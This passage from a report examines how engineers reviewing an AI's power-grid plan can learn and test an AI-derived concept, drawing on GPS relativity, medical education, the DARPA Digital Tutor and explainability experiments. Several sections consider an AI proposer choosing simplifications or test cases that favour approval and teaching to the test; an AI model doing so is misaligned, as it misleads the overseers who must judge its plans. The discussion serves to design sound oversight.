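where v is the lorry's speed and c is the speed of light. The strength of steel varies by vastly more than that, so the correction could never make an engineer prefer a different design.

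The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) are another matter. Each one carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time, and a receiver works out where it is from the signals of four satellites. A satellite's speed makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds a day compared with a clock on the ground, while the weaker gravity at its height makes it gain about 45. The net gain, as Ohio State University calculates it, is about 38 microseconds a day. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so this amounts to

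0.000038 s × 300,000 km/s ≈ 11 km

The physicist Neil Ashby, writing in Physics Today in 2002, also puts the navigational error after one day at more than 11 kilometres. The clocks are wrong by only about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which nobody would notice in a wristwatch. But they have to agree to within about 4 billionths of a second to keep errors below a metre, and Ashby estimates that the relativistic effects are about 10,000 times too large to ignore.

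The 11 kilometres is itself a simplification. The receiver solves four equations:

|r − rᵢ| = c(t − tᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here r and t are the receiver's position and time, and rᵢ and tᵢ are the position and time at which satellite i sent its signal. If all four satellite clocks were 38 microseconds fast, adding 38 microseconds to t would leave the equations unchanged. The receiver would get the time wrong but its position nearly right. It would misplace each satellite by about 15 centimetres, the distance a satellite travels in 38 microseconds. So the 11 kilometres is the error in the apparent distance to each satellite. It would become a position error of roughly that size if only some of the clocks were corrected.

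Someone deciding whether to correct the clocks on GPS satellites can safely use the simple figure. The clocks need correcting even if the figure is wrong, because national laboratories also use GPS to compare their own clocks. But the figure would mislead someone deciding whether ships could still navigate if every satellite lost its correction at once.

### The ranking test

These cases suggest a test, which is this report's proposal and not an established rule. Under this test, a simplification is acceptable for a decision if it doesn't change the ranking of the options over the range of cases considered. The nearest published idea is Strevens's, but his criterion is whether an inaccuracy makes a difference to what a model explains, not to a choice. Newton's mechanics is acceptable for choosing between two bridge designs, but not for deciding whether to adjust the satellite clocks, because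 it gives no reason to adjust them.

The options must include rejecting the plan. Otherwise a simplification could rank two bad plans correctly and hide that both are bad. Reviewers should also agree on the range of cases before applying the test, since almost any simplification will pass if someone leaves out the cases it handles badly.

Even when a simplification is acceptable, the teacher should tell the reviewer that it is a simplification and where it stops holding. A reviewer who doesn't know it is a simplification may reuse it for a decision it doesn't suit, and without knowing its limits can't tell when conditions have moved outside them. GPS World's *Inside the Box* clearly tells readers that it is simplifying when it says that satellite orbits are not perfectly circular, "but for now let's pretend that they are". A teacher would also have to say how far an orbit can depart from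 a circle before the answer changes.

### Simplifications that medical students did not outgrow

Gray and Holyoak (2021) defend imperfect analogies in teaching, as long as the instructor recognizes their shortcomings. For example, a cell can be compared to a restaurant kitchen, although kitchens do not reproduce by dividing. But warning students about the shortcomings may not be enough. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) found that medical students formed misconceptions from analogies even when teachers and textbooks had stressed that the analogies were inadequate.

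*Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding* (Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson, 1991) describes how the group chose what to study by asking teaching staff at medical schools across North America which scientific concepts mattered most in medicine. The researchers then questioned students in open-ended discussions, and in one study asked them to reason about a patient's case. This can reveal errors that asking for a definition would miss, because students have to explain how things work in their own words.

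One misconception was about what opposes the flow of blood. Besides overcoming resistance, the heart spends energy stretching the vessels and accelerating the blood with every beat. Teachers often compare blood vessels to household plumbing, but plumbing has rigid pipes and steady pressure, so the main obstacle to flow there is resistance, which depends mostly on a pipe's width.

The students had usually received the complete account, and they knew that blood vessels stretch. But they tended to interpret the new facts using the old picture. They thought that stretching mattered because it changed a vessel's width, and so its resistance. Some confused the blood's density, which affects how hard it is to accelerate, with its thickness, which affects resistance. An engineer who first hears that Q is a kind of spare capacity might likewise interpret everything she later learns about timing as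 a fact about capacity.

Misconceptions can also support each other. Many students believed that hearts fail because their muscle fibres stretch too far to contract strongly. Feltovich and colleagues traced this belief to four smaller errors, each of which made the others more believable. The belief came partly from teachers introducing heart muscle through skeletal muscle, which is simpler and more familiar but differs in ways that matter for heart failure. Failing hearts also enlarge, which seemed to confirm the belief, although the enlargement results from the failure rather than causing it. A teacher who corrects one of the four errors leaves three others that support the same wrong conclusion.

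One student oversimplified by treating acid and base as opposites that cancel out, and so ranked a patient's conditions backwards. The student reasoned that vomiting removes acid from the body and diarrhoea removes bicarbonate, which counteracts acid, so it was better for the patient to have both at once. The student had ignored dehydration, which would almost surely be worse with both.

The research has limits as evidence about teaching. Spiro and colleagues call the misconceptions common but leave the detailed results to other publications. We also can't tell from discussions with students what they would have believed if nobody had mentioned plumbing, and some of these ideas are hard however people teach them. The researchers accept that too much complexity too early confuses learners, and advise introducing the full account as soon as learners are ready rather than at the start.

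### Checking a simplification without knowing the full account

A reviewer cannot apply the ranking test without help, because it requires knowing how the options rank under the full account, and a reviewer who knew that would not need the simplification. The AI could make the comparison, but it is also proposing the plan, so it might choose simplifications that favour approval.

Even the experts' account may have gaps. Ashby discovered that the designers of GPS had accidentally left out a small effect of the Earth's rotation on the clock correction, and eight years passed before the specifications changed. The omission made the correction wrong by 1.2 parts in a trillion, which would have caused an error of about 31 metres a day if nobody had corrected the clocks from the ground.

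Reviewers can do part of the check themselves if they have a reliable bound on the error. If every option's simplified score is within e of its true score, an option that leads by more than 2e is also ahead on the true scores. Suppose a simplified account predicts 3 hours of blackouts this winter under the AI's plan and 10 hours under the current arrangement, and each figure could be wrong by up to 2 hours. At worst, the plan would lead to 5 hours of blackouts and the current arrangement to 8, so the plan is still better. If each figure could be wrong by up to 4 hours, the plan might be worse, with 7 hours of blackouts against 6.

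An engineer can do this arithmetic without understanding Q, but someone who understands Q has to establish the bound. A bound applies only to the quantity it was calculated for. Ashby notes that the tidal effects of the Moon and Sun change the rate of GPS clocks by less than one part in 10¹⁵, so the system ignores them. The same effects matter a good deal when calculating the satellites' orbits.

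Another partial remedy is to teach several simplifications that are wrong about different things. Spiro and colleagues recommend adding analogies that correct what earlier ones get wrong. For blood flow, students could also ask what uses up the energy the heart supplies, which brings in the stretching and acceleration that the plumbing analogy leaves out. If the options are ranked differently under two simplified accounts of Q, the engineers know that at least one account is wrong and that they need help. Agreement is weaker evidence that the accounts are right, because they may share a mistake. For example, comparing blood flow to the current from a battery would support the plumbing analogy, but only because a battery also pushes steadily, unlike the heart.

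The operator could also teach the fuller account to a few engineers, if they can learn it quickly enough, and have them check some of the decisions. Teaching only a few people saves effort, and Feltovich and colleagues think deep understanding takes so much effort to teach that schools should reserve it for the most important and difficult concepts. If the simplification reverses the ranking in 5% of cases, the chance that 20 random checks miss every such case is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and with 60 checks it falls to about 5%. But if the ranking reverses in only one case in 1,000, 60 random checks will miss every such case about 94% of the time. The engineers should therefore seek out unusual conditions as well as sampling at random.

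Sometimes people can put off the decision until they have a measurement. Before the first GPS satellite went up in 1977, its designers were unsure how large the relativistic correction should be, or even whether it should speed the clock up or slow it down. They built in an adjustable correction that covered every possibility and ran the clock in orbit for three weeks. The measured shift agreed with the calculation to within 1%. The grid operator could try the AI's plan in October with the old settings ready to restore, though if October were mild, the operator would learn little about how the plan would work in January.

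### Two simplifications of Q

Suppose the AI offers the engineers two simplifications, that all the battery sites behave identically and that Q is like spare capacity, but for timing. The engineers must decide whether to keep the transmission line in service or switch it out, and the grid rides out a fault if Q is at least 0.62. Each cell in this table of invented figures gives Q with the line in service and then with it switched out.

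| Conditions | Full account | Identical batteries | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild evening | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.78 |
| Frozen, windless evening | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.74 |
| The same, with the northern power station offline | 0.63, 0.55 | 0.64, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.69 |

The claim about batteries is never exactly right, but it is harmless for this decision because it gives the same ranking as the full account in every row. Its figures are off by at most 0.02, and the better option always leads by at least 0.05, so an engineer who had only the simplified figures and that error bound could trust the ranking.

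The comparison with spare capacity is exactly right in the first two rows but dangerous in the third. An engineer who relied on it would assume that losing the power station reduces Q by the same amount whether or not the line is in service. She would leave the line out of service, expecting Q to be 0.69. Q would actually be 0.55, and a fault would bring down the grid, which would have survived with the line in service.

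If the northern station is offline on only one evening in 100, the dangerous simplification has a much smaller average error than the harmless one, so engineers who chose by average accuracy would pick the dangerous one.

The AI could make the comparison acceptable by adding that it holds only while the northern station is running, which limits it to the first two rows. But the example of the medical students suggests that the engineers might forget this exception after the comparison had worked for months. It would be safer to make the exception part of the plan, so that the line returns to service whenever the northern station goes offline.

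## How fast adults can reach expert-level understanding

A few engineers could be taught the full account of Q so that they can check the simplifications everyone else relies on, but this is practical only if they can learn it in time. A common rule of thumb is that expertise takes ten years. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010), a report for the US Air Force, attributes this to the complexity of the work and the need for practice at hard cases, which come up rarely.

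The rule hides large differences between people. In 2007 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli reported that Argentine chess players who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average, but the fastest had needed about 3,000 and the slowest more than 23,000. At 20 hours a week, the fastest would take about three years and the slowest more than twenty.

Psychologists disagree about how much practice explains differences in expertise. Anders Ericsson argued that deliberate practice, meaning effortful work on specific weaknesses with feedback, matters most. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson replied that they had counted many activities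 that did not meet his definition. Macnamara's team acknowledged that deliberate practice is harder to define in professions, the category closest to reviewing AI plans.

Whoever is right, these percentages describe differences between people under ordinary training. They don't show how fast everyone could learn from a better course.

### Building a tutor from recordings of experts

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to build such a course for Navy information technology (IT) technicians. Its Digital Tutor was meant to give recruits in 16 weeks the skill that sailors normally gain in years at sea. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, evaluated it in *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) and several other reports.

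The designers first observed and interviewed technicians whom colleagues regarded as experts, to learn which problems and insights had made them good. They then looked for specialists who could also teach one person at a time. Candidates auditioned by tutoring a typical student for half an hour, and the designers chose 24, each for a particular part of the subject.

These tutors taught a 16-week course to 15 sailors, mostly one to one, while the project recorded everything they said. Someone who knew the material, usually one of the tutors, then worked with a software engineer to turn the recordings into lessons. The team built the course a segment at a time, tried each segment on learners and revised it until it worked. Finding the tutors and running the tutor-led course took about half the funding. Fletcher and Casebeer (2014) put the cost of the whole project at $35.5 million in *A Digital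 Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*.

The finished software monitors a learner repairing a real computer network and infers their approach. It uses this to choose the next problem and to discuss the current one, and it calls a human instructor when the discussion breaks down. Like the expert tutors, it rarely gives an answer or a direct hint. It asks for reasons after right answers as well as wrong ones. If a learner carelessly misapplies something they have already mastered, it lets them continue until they discover the error themselves. Fast learners get harder problems instead of finishing early.

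Learners spent about six hours a day with the software and two in a study hall with a Navy instructor. That comes to 640 hours over 16 five-day weeks.

### What the graduates could do

In spring 2012 the Institute compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 Fleet technicians with about nine years' experience. In teams of three, they spent two and a half days repairing faults on systems like those on Navy ships. The faults came from a database of about 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to specialists on shore. Three examiners agreed on a score from 0 to 5 for each repair.

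The Digital Tutor teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted (74%). The Fleet teams solved 52 of 100, and the classroom teams 33 of 87 (38%). Only the Digital Tutor teams attempted any of the hardest problems, and they solved three out of five.

The participants also took a written test, had an interview, and did a half-day exercise in finding security faults and a day-long exercise in building a network. In this table, a positive effect size means that the Digital Tutor's graduates did better.

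| Measure | Digital Tutor | Classroom | Fleet | Effect size against classroom | Effect size against Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair points per team | 132.4 | 49.5 | 70.0 | 7.98 | 4.19 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem attempted | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.85 |
| Unnecessary steps, per problem attempted | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 271.5 | 164.0 | 132.1 | 3.54 | 3.11 |
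| Interview, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Network building, out of 5 | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Security, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% | −0.03 | −0.97 |

An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. Early computer teaching programs averaged about 0.4 against ordinary classes, so 4.19 and 7.98 look barely believable. They are so large because Fletcher and Morrison divided by the variation between whole teams' totals, where good and bad luck on single problems largely cancels out. Morrison and Fletcher (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, had given effect sizes of 0.85 and 1.13 for the same exercise. Those figures match a calculation from scores on single problems:

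(3.78 − 2.00) / 2.09 = 0.85

Here 3.78 and 2.00 are the average scores per problem for the Digital Tutor and Fleet teams, and 2.09 is the standard deviation of those scores across all three groups. Both answers are correct. The published averages and standard deviations imply that even the weakest Digital Tutor team outscored the strongest Fleet team overall, but a Fleet team might well have done better on any one problem.

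Speed explains some of the gap, because a problem a team never reached counted as zero. On the problems they attempted, the Fleet teams averaged 2.8 points and the classroom teams 2.3, still well short of 3.78.

### How much to believe

Four teams per group is a small sample. The network exercise had only two larger teams per group, and the differences there were not statistically significant. But an earlier test of individuals also favored the Digital Tutor. After only seven weeks with an unfinished version, 20 learners averaged 26.6 out of 75 points on repairs, while 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. The main result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

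It is less clear how expert the Fleet technicians were. Fletcher and Morrison say that commanders had picked them out as especially capable, but the 2012 report says that they were representative of technicians with their experience. The Digital Tutor's graduates had overtaken many experienced technicians, but their interview scores suggest that they had not reached the top of the field. They averaged 2.65, where 5 meant knowing as much as the examiners, who were senior technicians and engineers.

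The tests also resembled the training. The designers built the course around Fleet work, learners practised on Fleet systems, and the repair exercise used Fleet faults. These were sensible tests because the Navy wanted people who could do that work, but they provide little evidence of how the learners would handle an unfamiliar kind of system. The classroom course had spent part of its time on civilian certificates. Fleet technicians on large ships often specialize, which would have hurt them on a broad written test. The learners took the tests within weeks of finishing, so the results don't show how much they later remembered.

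Other researchers would struggle to replicate the work from the published reports, which list the software's components and teaching rules but include none of its lessons or conversations. The closest thing to a replication was an 18-week version for military veterans. Of the 2,408 who registered, 837 completed the application, about 200 met the entry requirements and 100 started. Of those, 97 finished, and the other three left for non-academic reasons. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) reports that the 86 who looked for jobs started on an average of $73,000 a year, about what technicians with three to five years' experience earned.

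This is encouraging, since most of the veterans had been unemployed. But the trial had no comparison group, the lengthy application favoured determined people, and salary is only a rough sign of skill. Fletcher wrote or co-wrote all four of these reports. He and Casebeer call for more corroboration and for trials in other subjects.

### Hard cases, simulation and compressed experience

Drawing on a review of research and two meetings of training specialists, Hoffman and Feltovich think the most promising way to speed up expertise is to collect hard cases from experienced people and give them to learners in quick succession. An earlier Air Force program called Sherlock shows how much time this can save. According to Fletcher and Morrison, 20 to 25 hours of practice with it improved technicians' diagnosis of rare and difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. Technicians using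 Sherlock could move straight from one such fault to the next, while at work they might have waited months.

Suppose the grid has two frozen, windless evenings each winter with the northern power station offline. An engineer would take ten years to see 20 such evenings on the job, but could see 20 in a week on a simulator. Hoffman and Feltovich also recommend realistic simulation, feedback that comes neither too soon nor too late, and mentors who can point out what a learner has missed. They add that training research offers no universal recipe, and that for each general finding, some studies show no effect or the opposite effect.

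People forget sooner when they compress their practice than when they spread it out, and Hoffman and Feltovich note that skills can fade noticeably within days or weeks. An engineer who studied 20 dangerous evenings in one week of September might do very well on a test that Friday and badly in January. The best predictor of how much people retain after a break is how well they performed before it. She should therefore keep practising after she first gets the answers right, and return to the cases during the autumn.

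Hoffman and Feltovich are more doubtful about the highest levels of skill. They say the evidence behind the ten-year rule suggests that people cannot reach high proficiency faster, although they also describe military programs that seem to have achieved something close to it. Their proposed research focuses on the stages from apprentice to senior journeyman, where a journeyman is someone who can work without supervision. Top experts have to anticipate problems and use judgement in situations the rules don't cover, and a library of past cases can only partly prepare people for that.

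There is little evidence on how fast adults can reach expert-level understanding, because following learners for ten years is impractical. Hoffman and Feltovich suggest following several groups who start at different stages and combining the results. The military also makes expertise harder to study and to keep by moving people between jobs. Pilots, for instance, may go to a desk job just as they become highly skilled, then have to retrain.

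### Learning to see what an expert sees

People can learn some expert abilities in much less than ten years. In perceptual learning, people get better at recognizing things through repeated examples and feedback, often without being able to state a rule. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues trained 20 undergraduates to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four kinds of disease or injury. After each answer, the program showed the correct one and highlighted any abnormal area. It also adjusted the order of the images to each learner's speed and accuracy. Training took about 45 minutes on average.

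The students then sorted 20 new images and got 42% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They had learned something, but they were still wrong too often to be trusted with a diagnosis. To finish the training, each student had only needed three quick, correct answers in a row for each category, so finishing did not mean they had mastered the categories.

The researchers also tested for what radiologists call gist, the ability to sense from a glance that something is wrong. The students saw each image for half a second and said whether it was normal. Their average d′, a measure of how well someone tells normal images from abnormal ones, was 1.06. Random guessing gives 0, and 1.06 corresponds to about 70% correct for someone who doesn't favour either answer. They did almost as well on new images (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10). When they said they were guessing, they still scored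 0.68.

Students who learned the normal images more quickly were better at detecting abnormal ones when they felt sure of their answers, while the number of abnormal images they had needed in training made no clear difference. This suggests teaching reviewers thoroughly what a normal state looks like, though the fast learners may have been better at the whole task. The study also had no untrained group, so it could not rule out that diseased tissue looks a little odd even to untrained people.

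DiGirolamo and colleagues describe similar gains in earlier studies. Novices improved by about 20% at classifying hip fractures in X-rays after a day's training, and medical students improved by about 13% at classifying skin images after 17 minutes. In another study, people trained to recognize appendicitis reached 80% accuracy on new scans.

A reviewer might learn in the same way to recognize a dangerous state of the grid from pictures of its readings. She would then have part of the concept. But if she could only report a feeling that something was wrong, she could not say which change to the plan would fix it.

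### If the only expert were an AI

Human experts already understood the subject in each of these cases. Specialists tutored the sailors, others marked their repairs, and people who knew the right categories had labelled the skin images. Hoffman and Feltovich say that every successful demonstration of faster progress to high proficiency worked by capturing what the most experienced people knew and turning it into practice problems.

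The security exercise suggests what happens without such people. The Navy recalled the security tutor soon after the human-taught course began, and his replacements knew less about both security and tutoring. Much of the security teaching became lectures, and the problem carried over into the software. Security was the only exercise in which the Digital Tutor's graduates did no better than the classroom group. With so few teams, this result is only suggestive, but it fits Fletcher and Morrison's view that the quality of the original tutors matters a great deal.

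An AI that had worked out Q could remove some of the Digital Tutor's costs. Nobody would have to find 24 specialists, pay them to teach for 16 weeks and turn the recordings into software. If half of the $35.5 million went on finding tutors and running the human course, skipping those two steps would save nearly $18 million. A language model could also hold open-ended conversations, which the Digital Tutor's designers did not attempt, and trials in ordinary subjects suggest it could do so very cheaply. With a good simulator, it could produce as many hard cases as the engineers had time to study.

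The course would also be harder to develop. DARPA's designers could ask expert technicians which experiences had taught them most, but no person has ever learned Q, so designers of a course on Q would have no such experts to ask. They would also have to find out where beginners go wrong by watching the first engineers take the course. They would then need new beginners for testing each revision. An operator with 12 suitable engineers would run out after three trials of four engineers each.

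Checking the teaching would probably become the largest expense. The Navy's examiners could tell whether a repair was sound, and a bad lesson about networks would soon have produced networks that didn't work. To check what they were taught, engineers learning Q would need records of real faults, tests on equipment, or an independently validated simulator. The operator would also have no equivalent of the nine-year sailors to show what a competent person can do, and so no obvious standard for when the engineers had learned enough.

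Unlike the Navy's recruits, the engineers would not be starting from nothing. If Q builds on what they already know, they might need only days. If it takes as much new learning as the Navy course, the lessons would take nearly four months, and somebody would have to write the course first. DARPA started its project in 2005 and did not have a complete version to test until 2012.

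## Testing understanding on cases the learner has not seen

An operator that teaches its engineers about Q also has to test whether they have learned it. People easily confuse two ways of doing this. In an agreement test, the engineer looks at a new state of the grid and predicts the AI's assessment of it, while in an outcome test she predicts what the grid did. A good score on the agreement test shows that she has grasped the AI's concept, but only an outcome test can show that the concept is true of the grid.

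Suppose Q is largely an accident of the AI's training data, and the AI is right about only 12 of 20 new disturbances. An engineer who has studied hard gives the same answer as the AI on 19 of them, an excellent score for agreement. Because they differ on only one, she is right about the grid either 11 or 13 times. Someone tossing a coin would score 13 or more about 13% of the time, so even the higher score is weak evidence that she can judge the grid.

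An engineer who hasn't learned Q can also pass an outcome test if the test covers only mild evenings, when voltage is a good enough guide.

Where possible, Kim and colleagues would test whether a learner has grasped a machine's concept by checking whether her answers agree with the machine's. When the machine's answer isn't available, they would use results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. Preferring agreement makes sense if the aim is to understand the machine. For someone approving a plan, outcomes matter more, and agreement mainly helps to diagnose why she misjudged them.

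### Whether explanations help people predict an AI

Most of the research concerns simulatability, which is how well a person's predictions agree with a model's answers on new cases. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed using it to measure how well people understand a model, and they described two tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees a case and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the model's answer to one case and works out what would change it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the counterfactual task, asking people to change one attribute so that the AI decides differently. Other researchers change the case themselves and ask people what the model will do now, which is easier to mark.

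Hase and Bansal (2020) gave both tasks to 32 undergraduates in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In the forward task, students studied 16 decisions by a model that judged either whether a film review was positive or whether someone in census records earned over $50,000. They predicted the model's decisions on new cases, saw the 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted the same new cases again. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so a student who knew nothing about the model and always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

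Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each feature pushed the model towards its decision, raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71% (p = 0.014). Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points from about 63% (p = 0.032). But Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and even if no explanation worked, about one of them would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Students in the forward task also saw the examples twice, which may have helped by itself.

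Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, but the benefit to people may be even smaller. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference of roughly 14 answers in 700. Sometimes an explanation led people away from a correct prediction. For example, one participant reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger.

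When AI models replaced the volunteers, average gains ranged from 15 to 31 points. The AI judge also agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so experiments with AI predictors are a poor guide to what people will learn.

That limits what reviewers can take from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who report the most encouraging results. They had 18 language models make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a real case that differed in one or two details. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Since an easily predicted model leaves less room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

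normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized gain measures an improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, so an increase from 70% to 80% counts as a third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. However, an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer worked almost as well as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from unrelated models. Most of the benefit seems to come from reading any sensible reason for the answer.

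For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended requests, where explanations were less useful. Ordinary explanations from two models did not help AI predictors. When the models were trained to explain themselves, they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. If people respond the same way, a bad lesson could mislead an experienced engineer more than a novice.

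All of these experiments measured agreement. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) observed that few studies had tested whether explanations help people predict the truth rather than the model's output. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) describes a field experiment in Uganda that measured outcomes. Farmers who received data and learned concepts about fertilizer made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only the data. Profit depends on how the crops grow, so farmers could not earn it just by agreeing with the teacher. But the science was already well established, so the experiment tested the teaching more than the concepts.

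### Why a feeling of understanding is a poor guide

Asking the engineers whether they understand Q is unreliable, though it would take much less work than testing them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out step by step how some of them work. When the participants rated their understanding again, the ratings fell, because they had noticed gaps while trying to write the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

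The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as recipes, and film plots. It seems strongest for knowledge of how things work, which is what a reviewer needs. One proposed cause is that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for what they already know. An engineer who has studied Q with the AI always at hand could easily make the same mistake.

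Explanations can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In Hong and Roth's experiment, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 while accuracy hardly changed. Hase and Bansal's students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four explanations that did not clearly improve their accuracy, and their ratings did not predict which answers they would get right.

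*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 200 people felt they understood a simulated AI with how well they could predict its sorting of wavy curves. The AI sorted each curve by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a highlight marked that stretch. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only part of the stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

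| Share of the right stretch highlighted | Average correct | Agreed that they understood how the AI works | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

People in the bottom two rows did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet well over a third of them felt that they understood. (A fourth group, with 85% highlighted, averaged 62.5%.)

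Asking people to state the rule is better than asking how they feel, but it can miss some of what they know. With accurate highlights, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, which someone guessing would do only 0.6% of the time. Twelve of them named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other eleven may have been unable to put what they knew into words, or they may have learned a habit that happened to work on these curves. To tell which, an examiner could ask the engineer to change one setting so that a failing grid would survive, and to explain her choice.

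### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an engineer gets 15 of 20 yes-or-no cases right. There are 2²⁰ equally likely ways to guess 20 answers, and adding up those that give 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right answers gives

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

A guesser therefore scores 15 or more about 2% of the time. That is reasonable protection when one engineer takes the test once, but if 12 engineers all guess, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is about 22%. Letting someone retake the test until she passes also raises the chance that she passes by guessing.

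Guessing is also too weak a baseline. If voltage alone gives the right answer 70% of the time, an engineer who has learned nothing about Q can use it to score 15 or more out of 20 in about 42% of tests. The pass mark has to be one that engineers would rarely reach using only the old measures. A score of 15 out of 20 also leaves an engineer's true accuracy uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%.

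Small errors in the concept are much harder to find. In the earlier example, an engineer who thought of Q as a kind of spare capacity went wrong only when the northern power station was offline. Suppose her version of Q gives a different answer from the true one in 1% of cases. The chance that n random cases include no such case is 0.99ⁿ. For 20 cases that is 82%, so she will probably pass without anyone noticing. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one difference, the examiner needs

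0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

or about 300 cases. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the rate, so a difference in one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A grid with ten serious disturbances a year would need 30 years to supply 300.

Even then, the engineer would score perhaps 299 out of 300, and an examiner who looked only at the total would dismiss the error as a slip. Examiners need to look at which cases people get wrong and test them on more cases of that kind.

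They can also look for the difference deliberately. If the two versions of Q disagree on half of all frozen, windless evenings with the station offline, testing five such evenings gives a 97% chance of finding a disagreement, slightly better than testing 300 random ones. Knowing which evenings to choose is difficult, though.

### Who chooses the cases and who sees them

The AI should not choose the test cases, because it could pick those on which Q does well. The engineers and the managers who want the plan approved also have reasons to prefer an easy test. Engineers from another operator would be better choosers if they gain nothing from the result. They don't have to understand Q to know which conditions have led people to make mistakes before. A second AI system could search for other such conditions.

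Mayne and colleagues describe three ways to choose cases badly. Examiners may change only one detail at a time, which doesn't test how details combine. They may alter a case until it makes no sense, such as a July heatwave with frozen power lines. Or they may choose a case so far from the lesson that it tests something else. For example, if a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests how accurate the model is about dollar bills.

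Some cases should still come from outside the setting where people learned. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied people who learned how an AI assesses one disease and then moved on to a related one. Body mass index may affect the risk of heart disease and diabetes equally, while chest pain points more to heart disease, so someone who applies everything they learned about one disease to the other will make mistakes. People did best when the researchers taught them how the factors for the second disease differed from those for the first. For the same reason, the test for an engineer who learned Q from summer records should include winter cases.

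Rare, dangerous cases need their own score, with a pass mark high enough to reflect the harm a mistake could do. If a test contains 95 mild evenings and five that could end in a regional blackout, an engineer can fail all five and still get 95%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own measure, which is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. The random cases show how often the engineer is right in ordinary conditions.

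The teacher must not see the test cases either. A teacher who knows which evenings are in the test can raise scores by dwelling on them, without improving the learners' judgement of other evenings. This can happen without bad intent, because if developers reward an AI for its pupils' marks, training will favour whatever lessons raise those marks. The operator should also seal the records before the AI works out Q, not only before the lessons begin. Otherwise the AI may have fitted Q to the disturbances in the test, and success on them would prove little.

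Each set of cases can be used for only one round of testing, because once the engineers have discussed their mistakes with the AI, both have seen the answers. An operator with only 60 records will use them up quickly.

The agreement test also needs a reliable record of the AI's answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is not definitive. The examiner should run each case several times and leave out, or mark separately, those on which the AI is inconsistent.

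### Both tests applied to Q

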